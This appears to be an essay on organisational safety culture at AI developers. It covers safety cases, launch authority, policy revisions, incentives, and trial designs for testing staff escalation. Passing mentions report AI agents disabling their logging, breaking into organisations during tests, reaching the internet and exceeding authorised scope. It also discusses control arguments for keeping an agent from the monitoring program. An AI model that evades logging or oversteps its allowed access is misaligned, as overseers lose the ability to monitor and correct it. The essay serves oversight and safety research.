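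In the US Navy's submarine programme, a manager with a deadline can't overrule the office that sets the standards, because the two roles are separate. An AI company could copy this by requiring its safety authority to agree to each release and letting only the board overrule that authority, in writing. The launch should stay on hold until the board has answered, because an objection has little force if the company can release the model during the discussion.

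Anthropic will now automatically wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is mainly meant to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, but it also gives engineers two weeks to report anything odd they have seen.

### Safety cases

Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA's engineers had to prove that something was unsafe. A safety case, a written argument with evidence that a step is safe enough, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. If an engineer finds a serious gap in their argument, the work should stop until they fill it, even if she can't prove that anything will go wrong.

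Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers can make: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that it is unlikely to try (alignment). The inability argument has already failed for the agent that disabled its logging. The team could still make a control argument by showing that a separate program records everything and that the agent can't reach that program. An engineer could challenge this by trying to reach the program through the agent.

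Other industries have used safety cases for decades, but writing them can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

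The Nimrod's history shows that somebody has to be able to reject a safety case. It doesn't show that safety cases are useless, because a competent reader would have stopped at the open hazards. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training runs will also depend on somebody being able to reject the documents. A simple check is to count how many safety cases reviewers have sent back and see whether the team then changed the system or only the text.

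### A limit abandoned, or a limit corrected?

A limit set in advance gives an objection force because the employee only has to show that the company has reached it, without having to win the argument about risk again. For example, according to GovAI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

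Critics say Anthropic abandoned the limit once keeping it required a sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

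The timing supports these critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) said its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company removed the promise just as its models approached a point where it might have applied.

Anthropic's defenders say it corrected a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and advocated the change, pointed out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it wrote down this reason before it needed it.

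Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later protections so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

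But the company had not yet faced a situation in which pausing alone would not help, and it had found the old policy useful. Having to comply had pushed it to develop better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, at a reasonable cost. This suggests that the limit worked while it was manageable. Neither reading explains everything, since a requirement that is impossible to meet is a good reason to change a rule and also makes the rule very burdensome to keep.

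Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay development and release as needed to meet a similar standard. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition applies, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. In the more usual case, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

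An employee who wants a delay in that situation now has to persuade her managers that the risk justifies it. Anthropic still publishes its changes and the reasons for them, but not every developer does. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI removed a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places, without a clear justification.

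### Pauses and a withheld release in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, although neither had an unconditional promise that clearly required it.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| August, Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training |
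| September, OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training got access to the internet | 11 days |
| September, OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date reported |
| November, Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, and the next training run | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks for the training run |

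Most of these stops followed an incident, which fits David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI deals with problems after they appear. The withheld release is a partial counterexample, because the company acted on a test result before customers had the model. Reuters based its account on a Wall Street Journal report, so outsiders don't know who raised the problem or how close the decision was.

Anthropic's November delay is most relevant to the argument about one company pausing alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had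 fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic proved it would delay without a binding promise, which counts in favour of the February revision. But the company chose the date and length of the delay, and can end it when it likes. That discretion matters more to an employee who disagrees with her managers, because she can't invoke a pause that happens only when they already want one.

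None of these cases shows that an employee's objection caused a stop. Without naming anyone, companies could publish how many launches and training runs staff asked to delay each year, and how many of those managers delayed. Readers would learn more from these counts than from another statement of values.

### What the company rewards

Suppose a manager receives $60,000 if a model launches by 30 June and nothing if it launches in July. If a tester asks for two more weeks and that would delay the launch until July, the manager loses $60,000 by agreeing, though she may never think of it that way. The company can avoid this by paying the same bonus for any launch within a two-month window, or by tying the bonus to how well the team completed its tests. It should also keep the launch manager out of decisions on the tester's promotion.

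Companies could also pay people to report hazards, but there is little evidence from AI on this. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who work on complex systems or teach AI engineering. One said a former employer paid a bonus to an employee who had reported a potential failure in writing, if that failure later occurred. This is one person's recollection of one company, and nobody measured whether the bonus improved safety.

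The scheme is also flawed because it pays nothing for a warning that leads to a repair, but may pay a bonus after an accident if managers ignored the warning. This gives staff a reason to submit every failure they can imagine and wait for an accident. A better scheme would pay for reports that led the company to change something, with someone outside the team setting the amount.

Dyck and his colleagues found some evidence that money encourages reporting. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Employees there exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally not available. The industries differ in other ways, and rewards for proving a crime may not encourage people to give uncertain warnings about a model.

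Some companies discourage warnings without meaning to. Martelaro and colleagues heard that organisations had avoided looking for hazards because a written record could make them culpable later, and that some did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer staff. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward their most persistent critics. A company can start by promoting someone whose objection delayed a launch, if the objection was well founded when she made it. If it promotes only those whose fears came true, staff will learn to object only when they are certain.

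### What the European code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns "healthy risk culture" into a list of signs that an outsider could look for:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can openly challenge decisions about serious risks.
- People who assess those risks have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking.
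- In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- It doesn't retaliate against those who give authorities information about serious risks.

The code offers these as examples, so a company can sign it without doing all of them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would find it difficult to prove that a company's culture is unhealthy, but it could easily check whether the company has set up a reporting channel.

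The list is strongest on speaking up and protecting people who do. Only the signs about challenging decisions and acting on reports come close to giving objections force, and none of them requires anyone to have the power to stop a launch. The list is still useful to an engineer, who can cite it as a standard that her employer has signed and can't rewrite alone.

### Does competition defeat internal reform?

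A sceptic can accept everything above and still expect competition to defeat these reforms. A company that gives objections force will sometimes launch late. If its rivals don't, it will lose customers, then money and staff, until it either drops the reform or becomes irrelevant. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This extends the argument that a less careful rival will build it anyway from a single model to the company's rules.

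The argument is much stronger against long pauses than against most of these measures. An anonymous channel, a bonus without a cliff or a rule that the board must answer an objection delays a company by hours or days. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. A company might accept that once, but probably not before every launch.

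Delay can also cost less than executives fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because share prices move for many reasons and the company had been listed for less than two weeks, but it does count against the claim that investors always punish caution.

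Amodei also argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

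Competition is therefore a good reason to ask for rules that bind every developer, but companies should still protect their staff in the meantime. SB 53 and the AI Act already require rivals to take some of the less demanding measures. Amodei has proposed laws that would go further and let regulators block training, internal use or release when they consider the risk unacceptable. Under such a law, a manager who agreed with an engineer's objection would have less reason to fear that a rival could ignore the same danger.

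## Running a programme and testing whether it worked

A developer can change how its staff make decisions without waiting for new laws. But nobody has tested most of the available measures in an AI company, so the developer should introduce them in a way that shows whether they work. This is hard because even a large company may have too few teams for a simple comparison.

### The order of the work

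The programme can follow six steps:

1. *Name the decision.* "Strengthen our safety culture" is too vague to test. "An engineer who finds that an agent has contacted an outside server tells the security lead within a day" names a person, an action and a deadline.
2. *Take a baseline.* Before announcing anything, the company measures how often people do this now. It can use its records or stage a problem, which means planting a harmless imitation of a warning sign and seeing who reports it.
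3. *Match the intervention to the diagnosis.* The company finds out why people don't act and picks a measure that addresses that reason.
4. *Introduce it in stages.* Some teams start months before others, in random order.
5. *Compare.* The company compares teams that have started with teams that are still waiting.
6. *Keep it or drop it.* The company follows a rule that it wrote down before seeing any results.

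The baseline is easy to skip, but it can't be measured once the programme has begun. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, a study of phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password), researchers sent staff a fake phishing email in January 2024, before any training, and then about one a month for the rest of the year.

An outside interviewer can diagnose the cause by asking the people who ignored a staged problem why they did so. "That happens all the time" suggests drift (the normalisation of deviance). "My manager would have been furious" suggests fear. Someone who says "I reported the last one and they launched anyway" probably lacks authority.

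| Diagnosis | First intervention | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse-making | The decision-maker writes and signs a statement of the specific facts before deciding | The statements hardly change from one launch to the next |
| Drift | The team fixes its limits before testing, and an engineer from another team reviews the results | The team raises a limit whenever a result comes close to it |
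| Fear of speaking | Managers open meetings by describing a warning they wrongly dismissed, and staff get a protected channel | Staff still raise serious concerns only anonymously |
| Lack of authority | Any engineer can pause a test for a day, and an office outside the launch team decides on exceptions | Nobody uses the pause, or managers end every pause within the hour |
| Rewards for speed | Managers earn the same bonus for any launch within a two-month window | Managers who launch late still miss promotion |

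Many companies will have several of these problems at once. If staff are both afraid and powerless, the company should deal with their lack of authority first, because people who speak up and see no result will probably stop. The intervention for fear is also among the less certain ones. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found little research on how to improve psychological safety, even in health care, where people have long worried about it.

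### Why some teams should start later

Sensible programmes can make the problem worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month test of 14,773 employees at one company. Some who fell for a fake email saw a web page explaining their mistake, a common form of training. They became more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because the page made them wrongly feel that the company was protecting them. The company could not have known this without a comparison group.

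The comparison group has to face the same staged problems as the trained teams. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a study of 4,554 employees, concluded that phishing training works by reminding people of the threat, since few of them read the material. Staged problems are also reminders, so if only the trained teams received them, the company might credit its workshop with an improvement that came from the tests.

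A company can rarely train every team at once, but it can use the staggered start to test the programme. In a stepped-wedge trial, teams start at randomly chosen times, every team eventually takes part, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose a company has 24 teams of 10 people. It randomly divides them into four groups of six teams and stages a problem for each person every two months, beginning in January. A new group starts the programme after each of the January, March, May and July rounds.

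In the May round, the company can compare the 12 teams that have started with the 12 that haven't. If a rival's agents attacked a hospital in April, staff everywhere may have become more careful. That change would look like an effect of the programme in a before-and-after comparison, but not in a comparison within May, because all 24 teams heard the same news. The usual analysis combines both comparisons, so in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) relay advice to also report the same-month comparison separately.

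The order has to be random because managers would otherwise put forward their keenest teams, or their worst. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes this problem in phishing programmes, where companies usually assign training to the people who have just failed a test. Those people already differ from their colleagues, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the effect of the training.

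Researchers disagree about when it is fair to make some teams wait. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly suitable when people expect the intervention to do more good than harm, since nobody goes without it permanently. Hargreaves and colleagues object that if the benefit is already clear, a researcher has no ethical reason to delay it for anyone. They find the design most convincing when an organisation has to introduce something gradually anyway. An AI company with three trainers for 24 teams is in that position. But it shouldn't delay an obvious repair, such as disconnecting a dangerous test cluster from the internet, to keep the experiment tidy.

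### Effects that fade or build slowly

The usual analysis of a stepped-wedge trial assumes that a programme works fully from the start and never wears off. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that when this assumption is wrong, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at different times after the start, and some of the weights can be negative.

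The table applies their formula to four groups of 10-person teams, assuming a typical degree of similarity within teams. The effects are invented and are given as percentage-point reductions in failures to escalate due to the programme.

| Rounds since the team started | Weight | Effect that fades | Effect that builds slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 | 10 |
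| 4 | −0.15 | 0 | 20 |
| True average | | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Estimate from the usual analysis | | 21 | −3.5 |

Both programmes reduce failures by 7.5 points on average. The analysis estimates a 21-point reduction for the programme whose effect fades, which is more than it achieved in its best round, and makes the one whose effect builds slowly look harmful. A company that relied on these estimates would keep a workshop that stopped working after four months and drop a programme that was still improving.

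Statisticians can avoid the error by estimating the effect separately for each length of time since a group started, but this requires many more people. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* that common designs need roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many. Long-term effects are the hardest to estimate, because only the earliest group has been in the programme long enough to show them. Extra rounds help considerably before anyone starts but add little at the end.

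### How many people a test needs

The calculation is easier for a simple trial with two arms, in which half the teams get the programme and half don't. Suppose 40% of staff fail to escalate a staged problem, and the company hopes to reduce this to 25%. By convention, it wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level). Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula:

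people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 149 people per arm.

That would be enough if everyone behaved independently, but members of a team share a manager, a deadline and a sense of what counts as normal. Ten people from one team therefore provide less information than ten people from ten teams. The correction, known as the design effect, depends on the team's size and on how alike its members are:

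design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation

With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the correction factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The company needs 149 × 1.9, or about 283 people per arm, which means 29 teams in each arm and 580 people in total. Naqvi and colleagues say researchers commonly overlook this correction and so overestimate how much their data can show.

The correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable guess for answers to safety surveys. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU*, a study of intensive care for newborns, gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.30 for such answers. Nobody knows the correlation for engineers' reactions to a staged problem, and that figure matters a good deal.

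| Failure rate falls from 40% to | Within-team correlation | People per arm | Teams of 10 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 216 | 22 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 283 | 29 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 552 | 56 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 671 | 68 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper limits.

A trial in a company unit of 240 people cannot reliably detect even the larger improvement, a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 25%. Each arm would have 120 people, and dividing by 1.9 leaves the equivalent of 63 independent people per arm. A trial of that size would miss the improvement more often than it detected it. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the failure rate would have to fall from 40% to about 18%.

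### What a smaller company can do

The company can measure more often, staging two problems per person before the programme and two afterwards. It can then compare each team with its own earlier results, which removes much of the lasting difference between teams. In the unit of 240 people, this could give each arm as much statistical information as about 158 independent people, just above the 149 it needs. The calculation assumes that teams would keep their relative positions without the programme and that nobody learns to spot the tests. The company would also have to stage 960 problems for its engineers to deal with.

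Another remedy is to pool results across companies. Three companies with 20 teams each would have the necessary 580 people, provided each company chose at random which of its own teams got the programme, so that differences between companies didn't distort the comparison. They would have to agree on what counts as escalation and trust an outsider with embarrassing figures, and the legal work could easily take longer than the trial. The average might also hide the fact that the programme worked at one company and failed at another.

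The company can also measure an outcome closer to the decision it wants to improve, where the programme should have a larger effect. Suppose 60% of test reports to executives leave out the failed runs, and a new form is likely to cut this to 30%. If each person writes one report, detecting that change requires 75 people per arm, or eight teams, so a unit of 240 people is large enough. The drawback is that an executive can read a complete report and still approve a dangerous launch.

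Sometimes the company will have to decide on weak evidence. If failures in the unit of 240 fell from 40% to 28% in a simple two-arm trial, the 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 28 points. That result wouldn't show whether the programme works. The company could reasonably keep a measure that takes little time, such as a one-page statement before each launch, and run another round. A programme that takes every engineer away from work for a week needs better evidence. The company should write down both standards in advance, or managers will probably apply the lenient one to programmes they like.

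### The ethics of staged problems

Testing staff with a staged problem deceives them, and making the problem more realistic can make the deception worse. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university whose administrators find its fake phishing emails too simple. Its engineers train a language model on staff correspondence and send out personalised fakes. The results would be more accurate, but many employees would consider having their email read worse than the phishing.

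The greatest danger of staged tests in an AI company is that an engineer mistakes a real escape for a test. The company should tell staff to treat every warning as real, and someone on duty should be able to confirm within minutes whether an alarm is staged. It should also cancel planned tests during a real incident. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a committee of "trusted agents" met before each campaign to reduce the psychological impact on staff. A similar committee could reject tests that would frighten people or make a team lose a day's work.

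A simulation avoids much of this deception. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) had anaesthesia teams practise on a manikin while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. The researchers could observe who spoke up, and the teams knew that no patient was at risk. But people may speak up more readily in an exercise than on the evening before a launch.

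Consent is harder to arrange. Employees in both of Lain's phishing studies did not give individual consent, and the researchers worked within tests that the company already ran. An AI company has a weaker case for doing the same, because staged safety problems are not yet routine and a bad result could harm someone's career. It could announce that staged problems will occur during the coming year, explain each one soon afterwards, and let people withdraw their results from the research without their manager finding out. The announcement will make everybody more alert, so the baseline will look better than normal behaviour, but it affects all teams alike. Since employees can't easily refuse their employer, an outside ethics committee should approve the plan.

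### Who should hold the data

A university or research institute should hold the individual results and give the company only team-level figures, combining the smallest teams. The contract should forbid managers from asking for names and allow the researchers to publish whatever they find. It should set a date for deleting the names, because a court can demand any records that still exist, and deleting them after a lawsuit has begun may be illegal.

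The company shouldn't choose the measures alone either. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors set their own criteria and let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The same arrangement would suit a trial. The researchers must make one exception to confidentiality. If they discover a real danger, such as a test cluster that anyone can reach from the internet, they should tell the company at once, without saying who overlooked it.

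### How programmes go wrong

Suppose executives promise a bonus to teams that escalate 90% of staged problems. The easiest way to earn it is to escalate everything, and the security lead soon has 200 reports a week and no time to read them. The company should therefore also stage harmless oddities and count how often staff escalate them. It should vary the staged problems too, because staff warn one another. In the *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* study, nobody received the same fake email twice, and the emails went out at different times.

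Staff stop answering surveys honestly once they learn that managers read individual answers. If a manager quotes an anonymous comment in a meeting, staff will give more favourable answers in the next survey, and the company may mistake this for progress.

A programme can also become what Kroll and colleagues call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation looks safer without changing what it does. They warn that large numbers of irrelevant and incorrect documents can be worse than none, because they hide the choices people are still free to make. A company could report that 98% of its staff have completed the training even though no launch has changed. It would learn more by listing the decisions the programme changed.

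Kroll and colleagues describe a target from the technology industry that is harder to meet through paperwork alone. Engineers who run large online services give each service an "error budget", a permitted amount of failure. Once a service has used up its budget, they delay new features. Leaders can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An AI company could similarly delay new agent features after two unexplained containment failures in a quarter. However, error budgets work for online services partly because customers notice outages, and they may never hear about a containment failure. Error budgets are also unsuitable for disasters that must never happen, because they permit some failures.

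Once the last group has started the programme, it is hard to tell whether the effect is fading, because no teams are still waiting to serve as a comparison. A year later, the company can draw lots again to decide which teams take a refresher course first. If the teams still waiting for the refresher do as well as those that have taken it, then probably either the original effect has lasted or the refresher doesn't work. Comparing the teams' results with the baseline from before the programme will help to show which.

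The programme may also shift blame from leaders to engineers. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. An AI company shifts blame in a similar way if it tests whether engineers report problems but never what managers do with the reports.

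Suppose engineers escalate 60 of 100 staged problems before the programme and 75 afterwards, but managers act on only 15 each time. The company can truthfully announce that it has cut failures to escalate from 40% to 25%, even though managers still don't act on 85 of the 100 problems. It should publish both the share of problems escalated and the share acted on, and it should also test the executives who set the launch dates.
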